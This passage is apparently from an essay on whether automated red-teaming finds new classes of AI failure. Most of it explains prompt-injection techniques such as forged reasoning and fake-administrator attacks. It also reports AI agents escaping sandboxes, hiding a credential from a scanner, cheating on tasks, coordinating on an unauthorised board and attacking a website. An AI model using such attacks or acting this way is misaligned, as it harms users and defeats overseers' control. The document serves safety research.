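"Types" here means consequences and levels of risk. An attacker might be able to run code remotely because of a buffer overflow, a format-string flaw or a mistake nobody has described before, so the 50% figure doesn't show whether the underlying mistakes are new. The AI finds were less often trivial, but they weren't more often in the most dangerous categories, since only about 3% of each group was rated above medium risk.

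Even the difference in consequences may come largely from people's choice of targets. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports Google's explanation that research teams point AI agents at critical infrastructure and at the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges. The sample is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for flaws found by AI and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without requesting a CVE identifier.

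Google's main example belongs to an old class of flaw. An AI agent called Hacktron found that outsiders could inject commands into BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using the flaw within four days of its disclosure. An earlier Google report, which The Next Web covered in May, described an exploit that attackers had apparently developed with AI. It relied on a trust assumption that a programmer had written into the code. This kind of mistake isn't new either, but an ordinary fuzzer would probably have missed it because it was a design mistake rather than a memory error.

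### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Only a small group of people can classify what may be the year's most important AI discovery. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, during tests of unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These weaknesses are mathematical, so they affect even programs that implement the methods perfectly. They don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies are moving their systems to those standards by mid-2027. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

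The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so it is unclear how much the models contributed. A model might have found a weakness with almost no guidance, or a cryptographer might have suspected it and used the model to work out the details. According to the statement, researchers made the finds while testing models, which fits either account.

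Outsiders also can't tell whether the weaknesses are new in kind. Cryptographers often improve on known attacks, and a much faster version of an old method could be a serious weakness without being a new class. A previously unknown mathematical shortcut that worked against several algorithms would be a new class, because people would then know what to look for in other algorithms. Two companies made discoveries separately, but this is hard to interpret because they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

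Withholding the details gives defenders time to replace the affected systems. To classify the case, outsiders would need a description of the attack to compare with earlier published work, and a record of what the researchers told the models before the first result.

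## Does automated red-teaming of AI systems find new kinds of failure or more of the known ones?

Automated red-teaming of language models has so far found mostly new examples of failures that people had already described. The newest systems also come up with techniques that surprise their designers, and one writes down why its attacks work and tests the explanation. But people still choose the kind of failure to look for, and none of the systems examined here clearly discovered a new class.

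### Glitch tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Developers often build the vocabulary from a different, smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that hardly ever appear in the training text.

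In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were studying how models group tokens when a clustering program turned up some odd strings, including ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, a Reddit username. The program gave no sign that anything was wrong with the strings, and the researchers found the failure by asking models about them. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, it answered with an unrelated word. Other strings of this kind, now called glitch tokens, produced evasions or insults.

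Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, built an automatic detector from the explanation that such tokens are under-trained. It looks for traces that a lack of training leaves in the model's own numbers:

- Some models keep one vector for reading a token and another for writing it. The reading vector learns only from text that contains the token. If the token never appears, the vector keeps its small starting values or shrinks towards zero, so an unusually short vector is suspicious.
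- Other models use one vector for both jobs. At every step, training pushes all the tokens that are never the right answer in a similar direction. The detector averages the vectors of tokens that are known to be unused, calls the result u, and compares each token's vector e with it:

**distance = 1 − (e · u) / (length of e × length of u)**

A distance near zero means the token points the same way as the unused ones. The detector then tests the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that make an ordinary token very easy to repeat. It confirms a token as under-trained if the model gives it less than a 1% chance of coming next.

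Land and Bartolo checked this shortcut on OLMo, a model whose training text is public. They confirmed 191 tokens by testing all 49,575 eligible ones, and 175 of those 191 (92%) by testing only the 993 most suspicious, a fiftieth as many.

| Model | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 999 | 49 |
| GPT-J 6B | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 993 | 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 |
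| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 5,117 | 3,161 |

The differences between models fit the explanation. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it has four times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 Medium. One of them is ` SolidGoldMagikarp`, which the detector did not confirm in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX's developers used the same dataset for the vocabulary and the training, and the model has very few confirmed tokens.

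The confirmed cases in the 24 models that Land and Bartolo list add up to about 11,200, but this counts some tokens several times because models share vocabularies. A confirmed token is one that the model can't readily produce, and it may be harmless. Still, the history follows the pattern closely, since people noticed a few strange cases and worked out the mechanism before a program found thousands more in models that nobody had examined by hand.

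### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed publicly that a short message could override the instructions of an application built on GPT-3. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack within days, by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form meant for data. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect version, in which the instructions are in material that the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page it is summarising for its user.

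People therefore produced the first instances, chose where to look, judged the results and recognised the class of failure. Automated attackers came later and have been very effective. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its safety rules). Most of the defences were said to let almost no attacks through, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

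One of the methods resembles a fuzzer. A language model modifies earlier attacks, the program runs each new version against the defended system, and a second model rates from 1 to 10 how close it came to succeeding. The highest-rated versions become the starting points for the next round, so the ratings guide the search as coverage feedback does in fuzzing.

This search tried encodings, foreign languages, unusual file formats and various disguises without hints from people. Nasr and colleagues wrote that "at a glance" they saw no completely new strategy among them. This was an impression rather than a systematic check, but they know the field well and had good reason to report a discovery. The search had found many ways through particular defences, all using known ideas.

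### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, an attacking model from OpenAI, is a stronger test of what automation can do. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and makes similar attempts more likely. They started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main products.

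The method is self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models train against one another. One round goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a task for a defender, such as searching the web or editing code. It also picks a place where outside text enters the task and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises the attack.
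3. Automatic checks reject any attack that a real outsider couldn't carry out. A rejected attack earns no reward.
4. The defender carries on with its task with the final attack in place. Programs or other language models judge whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender completed its work.
5. Training adjusts both sides, so each faces a stronger opponent next time.

This arrangement kept the attacker from settling on one trick. During training, its success rate dipped whenever the defenders learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions appeared early, and more elaborate deceptions only later. When Wallace and colleagues used a single defender, the attacker often used a narrow range of methods. Against several defenders with different weaknesses, it tailored its attacks, and an attack that beat one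 model often failed against the others.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside its training environments. An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three objectives. It had to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a costly new item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three by posing as a trusted administrator.

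GPT-Red was thus free to write its own attacks, but people chose almost everything else, including the kinds of harm, the tasks, the places where an attack could go and the rules for judging success. GPT-Red would have received no reward for finding a defender's failure that was unrelated to the attacker's goal. In terms of the four attribution questions, GPT-Red produced instances, and its designers chose where to search and supplied the oracle.

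### Forged reasoning

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red discovers novel attacks, and their main example is forged reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In this attack, outside text imitates that reasoning, and the model treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. They call the attack "independently novel" when GPT-Red found it, and credit another team with discovering it concurrently.

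The other team probably published first. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui entered forged reasoning in a red-teaming challenge that OpenAI ran on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, a blog post by ndurner, another prize-winner, describes their entry and the closing symposium where the winners presented their work. The challenge took place in August 2025, judging by *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement from MCML, a German research centre. Wallace and colleagues give no date for GPT-Red's discovery, but they write that they had trained its precursors over the previous six months, which suggests late 2025 at the earliest.

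GPT-Red may still have reached the idea without help, but it began as GPT-5.5, whose training text could have included a description of the attack. Kettle had the same problem when he asked a model for new web attacks and got back ideas from his own publications.

Even if GPT-Red had been the first to find forged reasoning, the attack would probably be a variant of known ones. By 2024 researchers had described attacks that imitate a developer's instructions and others that invent earlier replies by the model. A tester who knew about both could have tried forging the reasoning of a model that writes it out.

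People found the explanation, which was the more important discovery. Developers label each piece of text to tell a model whether it comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose that models judge the source mainly by how the text sounds, and much less by its label. They designed the attack to test this idea, and it succeeded about 60% of the time across six models that had resisted nearly all standard attacks.

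Three further experiments support the explanation:

- When the researchers rewrote the forged reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. When they kept the style and made the argument absurd, it hardly changed.
- They put identical passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then gave the model a conversation and labelled all of it as the user's words. The classifier still gave the passages that sounded like reasoning an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning.
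- In 1,000 attempts at ordinary prompt injection, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% of the time where it measured the most.

The last result matters most for deciding who recognised the class, because Ye and colleagues connected forged reasoning to other prompt injections through one mechanism. A tester who knows the mechanism can look wherever text can sound more authoritative than its source. GPT-Red had produced examples of it, including a message from a fake administrator, but its training rewarded only successful attacks and did not require it to explain them.

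Once OpenAI knew about the technique, automated training made its models much better at resisting it. On a test of forged reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, resisted 95.9%. Ye and colleagues argue that such training mostly teaches models to memorise known patterns. OpenAI's results count partly against this, because GPT-5.6 also resisted between half and 89% of attacks in groups that the researchers had kept out of its training. But those attacks were still prompt injections, and GPT-Red had written many of them.

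### A system that keeps explanations

Most automated attackers save only the attacks that work. If a saved attack later fails, a tester can't tell whether the developers fixed the weakness or the attack just doesn't suit the new situation. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) describes a system called AHA that saves a claim about why the attack worked. Each claim, called a vulnerability concept, states a mechanism, the condition that makes it possible, and an observation that would disprove it.

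One concept, for example, is that a coding agent may accept a person's claim to own something in place of proof when nothing else checks whether the person has permission. The concept would be wrong if the agent verified ownership. AHA recorded eight results in favour of this concept and none against.

AHA divides the work among language-model agents. One proposes and commits to a hypothesis before another designs an attack based on it, which makes it harder to invent an explanation after a lucky success. The system runs the attack on a copy of the target in an isolated environment, and a third agent reads the record and decides whether it confirms the hypothesis, refutes it or is inconclusive. Every ten rounds, a fourth agent reviews the collection for gaps, weak hypotheses and attacks that merely exploited the scoring.

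A concept has to pass a numerical test before the system relies on it. If c results have confirmed it and f have refuted it, the requirements are:

**c ≥ 3 and (c + 1) / (c + f + 2) ≥ 0.6**

At least one of the confirmations must also be a successful attack. Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or 0.67, so the concept passes. A second refutation lowers the result to 4/7, or 0.57, and the concept fails.

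Mao and colleagues tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with three different models and three existing collections of test tasks. AHA kept 117 concepts. With one attempt at each new task, attacks based on these concepts succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best competing method. Part of that gap may come from the attacking model, because most of the competing methods used a different one. In a smaller comparison with the same attacking model, AHA tied the best competitor on one collection of tasks, led by about one percentage point on another, and led by about 11 points on the third.

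The explanations themselves seem to help. Removing the step that checks results against the hypothesis lowered success by about 13 percentage points on average. In one setting, removing the reviewing agent barely changed how often attacks worked during the search, but it cut success on new tasks by almost 18 points, apparently because the system kept more explanations that fitted only the tasks used in the search.

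Repairs are a better test of whether the explanations are true. Mao and colleagues wrote a patch for each group of related concepts, aimed at the condition that made the attack possible, such as a missing permission check. On the collection where they tried this, the patches lowered the matching attacks' success rate by an average of 36 percentage points. If the stated conditions had been irrelevant, removing them should have done little, though a patch might also work by making an agent more cautious in general. With all the patches in place, about a third of the attacks still succeeded.

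AHA comes closer than GPT-Red to recognising a class of failure, because it states a mechanism that can be used to search successfully for failures in other models. Concepts that AHA had learned from one model kept, on average, 88% of their effectiveness when the researchers used them against another. AHA also uses a fixed rule to decide which ideas to keep, whereas with Kettle's HTTP Terminator a person had to pick the important idea out of many weaker ones.

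AHA found no clearly new class of failure. Its concepts fall into eight families, which include false claims of authority, harmful tasks split into innocent-looking steps, fictional framing and fake signs of trustworthiness. People had already used all of these on language models, and con artists used some of them long before that. AHA does look for new mechanisms, but it counts a mechanism as new if it is absent from its own records. Its goals and rules for judging success also came from existing test collections. An individual concept among the 117 might be new under a narrower definition, but Mao and colleagues don't compare each one with earlier work.

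### How papers measure novelty

Researchers often measure an attack's novelty by its distance from the nearest known attack. A program turns each attack into a vector, so that texts with similar wording or meaning get similar vectors, and calculates the distance between them, usually with the formula that Land and Bartolo used to compare tokens. This method takes little computation and is repeatable, but it measures how different two texts are, and two very different texts can exploit the same mistake.

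To see how this goes wrong, suppose each vector has only two numbers, a known attack is at (1, 0), and anything more than 0.3 away counts as new.

| Attack | Vector | Distance from the known attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism, reworded | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | New |
| New mechanism, familiar wording | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.04 | Known |

Both verdicts are wrong. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers and capture meaning better than this, but AHA's results suggest that the problem remains. Mao and colleagues measured how similar the descriptions of their concepts were, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The average was 0.281 for concepts in the same family and 0.218 for those in different families. With such a small difference, similar wording is weak evidence that two attacks share a mechanism. The descriptions were also of mechanisms, which ought to be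 easier to sort than the attacks themselves.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that mutates example prompts people have selected and tests the results on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The researchers report 47 vulnerabilities, including "12 novel attack patterns". They describe their novelty score as distance from the starting examples and from patterns in public benchmarks. All 47 vulnerabilities belong to six categories that the researchers chose beforehand, such as leaking data and misusing tools. The 12 patterns may well be new ways to cause those failures, but the system had no category for any other kind of failure.

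The way the system detects failures narrows the search further. It checks each answer for telltale words, compares it with examples of known failures, and looks for odd behaviour, such as unusual length or inconsistency. Only the third check comes close to a general oracle. An answer that is harmful in an unfamiliar way could score low on the first two because it doesn't resemble the known failures. A system can therefore reward attacks for differing from earlier ones but still detect only known kinds of harm.

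Wei and colleagues also switched off the rule that forces the attacks to differ from one another, and the number of novel patterns fell from 12 to 6. These totals don't show whether variety helps the search reach new weaknesses or whether a rule favouring different texts just produces more texts that a distance measure counts as different.

Experts also rated each vulnerability's novelty from 1 to 10 by comparing it with existing benchmarks and public reports. This rating is closer to a measure of whether earlier descriptions would have led a tester to look for the vulnerability, but it depends on what the experts have read, and a rating of 7 doesn't identify which part of the attack is new. Wallace and colleagues judged the novelty of forged reasoning by whether anyone else had found it at the time. The same attack can be novel by one of these three standards but not another, so counts of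 novel attacks can't be compared directly between papers.

### Are people or machines better at it?

In 2025, people still did better than automated search in one of the most careful comparisons. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and they tested their automated search on 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

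This doesn't settle the matter, according to the appendix to their paper, because the 100% combines the attempts of up to several hundred people per scenario. The search had only one run, and its results vary a lot from run to run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

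An average participant would be a poor standard too, because open competitions attract beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. Counting attempts doesn't make the comparison fair either. A program can make hundreds of attempts while a person writes one, so it may need more tries and still finish sooner or cost less. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The scoring can also be misleading. In one of Nasr and colleagues' automated tests, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which exploited a known tendency of language models and revealed nothing about the defence. In the human competition, judges had to settle appeals when the automatic scoring was wrong. In GPT-Red's training, some attackers made harmless requests that happened to break an ambiguous rule, and the scoring program counted the defender's reasonable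 answer as a failure.

By 2026, automated attackers had overtaken people on a different test. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, removed the human-written attacks, and had models write new ones against the same defender, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it out. It did better when it could practise on the defender, and GPT-Red did best.

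| Test | People | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 29 scenarios, success by anyone | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues, best person who tried all 29 | 75% | 69% |
| Wei and colleagues, vulnerabilities found with equal numbers of queries | 12 | 47 |
| Wallace and colleagues, scenarios from the 2025 competition | Lower success rate | Higher success rate |

Wei and colleagues' figures come from a comparison with three experts in which both sides had the same number of queries. Nasr and colleagues point out the drawback of this method, which is that a query takes a person far more time than it takes a program.

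Wallace and colleagues write that people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red". Their test couldn't have shown this, because it gave people and GPT-Red the same scenarios and goals. Nasr and colleagues' competition had the same limit, and so did Wei and colleagues' comparison, which used six fixed categories. All three measure how well people and machines find failures within classes that were already defined. It is reasonable to conclude that the best automated attackers now match or beat most people at this, but the comparisons give almost no information about whether people or machines are better at finding new classes.

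### Failures that nobody had asked about

An automated audit of a model's general behaviour could in principle get round this limit, because it doesn't have to start from a particular attack. One example is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One model then plays the user and simulates any tools, the model under test responds, and a third model scores the conversation for a list of worrying behaviours, such as deception. The conversation can reach situations the researcher didn't plan. But if the model under test does something that isn't on the list, it will be noticed only if the scoring model mentions it anyway or a person spots it in the transcript.

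People using such tools do report failures under new names. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger’s Compliance, and More*, tested gpt-oss-20b with a systematic tool called Jailbreak Oracle. They use "quant fever" for an excessive pull towards numerical targets and "reasoning blackhole" for a loop in which the model repeats the same thoughts. The researchers came up with the names, so these would be weak counterexamples at most. The failures are probably variants, because people already knew that language models can get stuck in loops and that AI systems may pursue a target at the expense of what their users want.

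The clearest recent example of a failure that nobody was looking for came from ExploitGym, a set of experiments in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI meant to keep the agents completely isolated from one another. According to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, many agents looked for a way to cheat, usually after OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. While looking, they noticed traces of other agents in a software store that they all used. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

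Nobody prompted the agents to produce this failure, and no oracle in the experiment checked for an unauthorised message board. In this way it resembles the reward-hacking cases, where programs exploited a fault while people were measuring something else. It is harder to argue that the class was new. Cheating on an impossible task is a form of reward hacking, and researchers had already written about AI agents that secretly cooperate. A tester who had read that work could have checked whether supposedly isolated agents shared any storage. The episode is therefore best counted as a very large and unexpected instance of known classes. It came to light because the agents' behaviour had consequences outside the test, not because an automated audit flagged it.

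## What does the pattern predict for AI red-teaming, and how could the prediction be tested?

If the failures of AI systems follow the same order as software flaws, four things should happen:

- Automated tools should find a burst of variants within months of people naming a new class of failure.
- The developers' first fix should often miss some of those variants.
- A clean result from an automated test should be good evidence about the classes its designers had in mind and weak evidence about any others.
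- The first instances of new classes should come mostly from users, incidents, accidents and people who look into odd results.

### What would refute each prediction

Glitch tokens seem to show the expected burst of discoveries, but they are a well-known success, so a fair test must include every class that people named in a given year. For each class, researchers would count the distinct instances that testers found per month before and after the naming, on the same models and with the same amount of testing. They would also reread older reports, because a new name leads people to relabel cases they had filed under something else. The prediction fails if the monthly count for most classes doesn't at least double within six months, or if people working by hand find most of the new instances. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so researchers should set them before they start.

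To fix a weakness in a model, developers usually collect attacks that work and train the model to resist them. A large collection doesn't guarantee a good fix. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then retrained the model on each tool's attacks and tested both versions against three kinds of attack that weren't used in the retraining. At worst, the version trained on PISmith's attacks failed on 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other version. The researchers think both tools kept rewording a few successful tricks, so PISmith's extra attacks added little to the training.

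The experiment was small. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the percentages stand for 19 and 11 tasks out of 40, and that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already broken them. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

Training can also move a weakness somewhere else. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained early versions of a model to recognise malicious instructions in tool output, and that those versions became more likely to obey instructions in text a user had pasted. One general reason fixes fall short, according to Mao and colleagues, is that most automated attackers record that an agent failed but not which condition made the failure possible. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares patching one marginal issue after another to sitting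 on a time bomb (thezvi, Substack).

To test the prediction about first fixes, researchers could recruit testers who know the mechanism but didn't write the fix. As soon as developers announce the fix, the testers would get a set budget to find variants that still work. The prediction fails if they find none for most classes of failure. OpenAI's results with GPT-5.6 suggest that a fix can cover many variants that its developers never showed the model.

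A short calculation shows why a clean test can mean so little about untested classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two classes of failure each have a 50% chance of being present in a model. An automated test would catch the class it targets 95% of the time and would stumble on the other class 2% of the time. After a clean result, the chances that they are present are:

**Targeted class: 0.05 / (0.05 + 1) = 4.8%**

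**Other class: 0.98 / (0.98 + 1) = 49.5%**

Even a broad search can leave a class of attacks largely untested. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one technique, which disguises text as part of the conversation's structure, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could have used the same technique but evidently hadn't fully explored it. An attacker needs only one technique that works, so a test that omits the class of attacks a model resists least will overstate the model's robustness.

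Researchers could test this prediction by tracking failures in many models after release. Models that passed a test should have fewer failures than other models in the classes the test covered, but about as many in classes that people named later. If the reduction is equally large in both, the prediction is wrong, and developers can infer more from clean results than the pattern implies.

OpenAI's experience with a model built for long tasks fits the prediction about where the first instances of a failure come from. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that earlier tests had missed and that appeared when staff used the model internally. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but a benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox meant to keep it off the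 public internet, then published the results. In another, it split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents.

Testers already knew that AI agents sometimes break restrictions to finish a task, so this probably wasn't a new class. A proper test would take every class that people name after a set date and ask the four attribution questions about each. The prediction fails if automated searches found the first instance of more than half of these classes. As with the historical record, researchers would also have to allow for how much searching people and automated tools each did.

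### Where the comparison with software weakens

When a kernel sanitizer reports the use of freed memory, there is little doubt that it has found a bug, but whether a chatbot's answer is deceptive often depends on the context, and careful people may disagree. The lack of a clear test for failure strengthens the prediction that people will find most new classes of failure, because a tool can't keep a failure it doesn't recognise. It weakens the prediction of a burst of variants, since someone has to judge each suspected one. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) adds that engineers can usually read source code to learn why a program failed, while the cause of a model's failure is often obscure. This makes a first fix more likely to treat the symptom and miss variants.

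Retraining a model can change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the fix, which a software patch seldom does. A patch to bash, for example, left most of the program as it was. Retraining may remove variants that nobody has found, or create new ones, as in Anthropic's early versions. It could therefore either strengthen or weaken the prediction about first fixes. It strengthens the prediction about clean tests, because a clean result applies only to the version tested. It also makes a burst harder to measure, because old attacks may stop working before anyone counts them. Researchers would need to keep frozen copies of the models.

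The boundaries between classes are vaguer too, which makes all four predictions harder to refute. Damianakis and Psounis also wrote *SoK: PIAtlas*, a taxonomy that sorts prompt injections into six classes by how the attacker builds the text. They compared it with 44 earlier schemes containing 1,488 categories and found nothing that needed a seventh class. They treat forged reasoning, for example, as another case of faking part of a conversation. Almost no future attack would be new if researchers counted only these six classes, but new classes might appear every month if they counted the taxonomy's 131 narrowest entries.

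The taxonomy has explicit rules for adding a class. A new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, not fit as a technique within an existing class, appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and call for a different kind of defence. The first two rules suit a test of discovery, but the three-source rule doesn't, because no class could meet it on the day it was first discovered.

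Finally, one failure may affect many models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that some families of attack worked across models and scenarios. This strengthens the prediction of a burst, because a tester can try a new attack on every available model within hours. But researchers must decide whether to count an attack that works on 13 models as one instance or 13. A flaw in shared code gets one CVE, and no equally simple rule exists for models that different companies trained separately.

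Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to transfer to weaker ones, but not the other way round. A model that resists attacks borrowed from weaker models may therefore still be vulnerable. But the result also suggests that some models are more robust in general. If that robustness extends to classes of failure nobody has named, a test that finds no failures is stronger evidence of robustness than the pattern predicts.

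### The case that the pattern will not last

The tools behind the historical pattern could not generalise. A language model can read about one failure and suggest where a related one might occur, judge an unfamiliar result against a broad idea of good behaviour, and describe the mechanism behind a failure. On this view, the pattern came from the limits of earlier tools and will end as language models replace them.

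*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) provides some evidence for this from OpenAI. It describes AI judges that read ChatGPT conversations and look for signs that a user has become more upset or frustrated. The judges then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group similar cases. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's written rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened. Nobody told the judges which failures to expect, so a worsening mood works as a general oracle. More capable judges also did better on a test set labelled by human experts.

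The failures Sheahan lists include false promises to work in the background and a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the request was ambiguous. Most of them broke a rule that OpenAI had already written, so they aren't clearly new classes. Users also produced the first instances, as the pattern predicts. But an AI system noticed the problem and described what the cases had in common, whereas people did both in the older examples. If AI systems start to identify classes that nobody had described, the prediction that people recognise new classes will be wrong, even if the first instances still come from ordinary use.

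The evidence from automated research on attacks is mixed. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote and tested new attack algorithms, starting from a library of more than 30 known ones. Their best algorithm succeeded in every test against a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods, and new ideas were rare. On a simpler practice task, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 got its error score down to 0.12 with the library but only to 2.12 without it. The researchers suspect their setup held the agents back, because an agent had to run a complete attack before it learned anything. Human researchers also build on earlier work, so dependence on a library doesn't show that a system can't invent.

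How long the pattern lasts depends largely on whether discovery is harder because ideas are scarce or because failures are hard to recognise. The OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox had earlier disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so language models can evidently produce new ideas, at least in a subject where others can check a proposed answer step by step. If a shortage of ideas is the main obstacle in red-teaming, the pattern may not last long. It should last longer where nobody can say clearly what counts as a failure, though Sheahan's results suggest that models are getting better at judging that too.

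### A test with a cutoff date

A direct test would ask whether an automated system can find classes before people name them. It could run as follows:

1. On a chosen date, the organisers freeze an automated red-teaming system, including its training, instructions, tools and rules for judging success. They also keep copies of the AI models that it will attack.
2. The system and a team of people get the same models and the same amount of money. Each side may submit up to 200 reports. Every report needs a working example and an explanation that someone else could use to find more.
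3. The organisers seal the reports. Over the next 18 months, an independent panel lists the new classes that people or other systems describe publicly, using a definition that it fixed in advance.
4. The panel removes any class that nobody can reproduce on the frozen models, since neither side had a chance to find it.
5. Judges who don't know who wrote each report decide whether it matches a class on the list.

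The limit of 200 matters because a system that submits enough vague ideas will eventually match something. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) uses a similar limit. Because nobody can list every valid idea, it scores a fixed number of research forecasts against papers from the following three months. An unmatched forecast may still come true later, and the red-teaming organisers should likewise keep unmatched reports and check them again after the 18 months.

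Both sides would also look for 40 classes that people had named before the date, for comparison. And the organisers would add some decoys to the judges' list, meaning plausible descriptions of classes that don't exist. Matches to decoys show how often the judges see a match by luck. The results might look like this, with every number invented:

| | Known classes found, of 40 | New classes found, of 16 | Decoys matched, of 16 |
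|---|---|---|---|
| Automated system | 36 (90%) | 2 (13%) | 1 |
| Human team | 24 (60%) | 5 (31%) | 1 |

The system's drop from 90% to 13% fits the pattern's prediction and is far too large to be chance. The comparison with people is much less certain. If both sides were equally good at finding new classes, people would still lead by this much or more about one time in five. With four times as many new classes and the same percentages, that chance would fall to about one in a hundred, so organisers would probably have to repeat the test and combine the results. Judging by the decoys, one of the system's two matches could also easily be luck.

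If the system had instead matched ten of the 16 new classes, twice as many as the people did, the pattern's prediction would have been wrong. The judges should score examples and explanations separately, because a report would be a strong counterexample only if both were correct.

Some of the sealed reports may describe dangerous flaws, so the organisers would be ethically obliged to tell the affected developers privately. A developer might then publish the flaw and name the class of failure, so the panel should credit the side whose report led to the publication.

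### Leakage and matching

Freezing a system today and waiting avoids most leakage, since its training data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. But the system will be out of date by the time the results are in. Researchers could get results immediately by using a past cutoff date if they had a model whose training data ended before that date. *HindSight* (2026) tested whether a language model's ideas anticipated papers published after June 2023, but the model's training data ran to December 2023. That data may therefore have included papers from the first six months of the test period.

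Blocking access to newer documents doesn't solve the problem, because a model may remember them from training. *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten later papers and asked what was in them. The models showed no reliable recall, but this is only a rough check, since a model might use an idea without being able to connect it to a title. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared one model's results on papers from before and after its training data ended, and found no clear advantage on the earlier ones, which the model could have remembered. The same check wasn't possible for the other three models from 2026, because their developers hadn't said when the training data ended.

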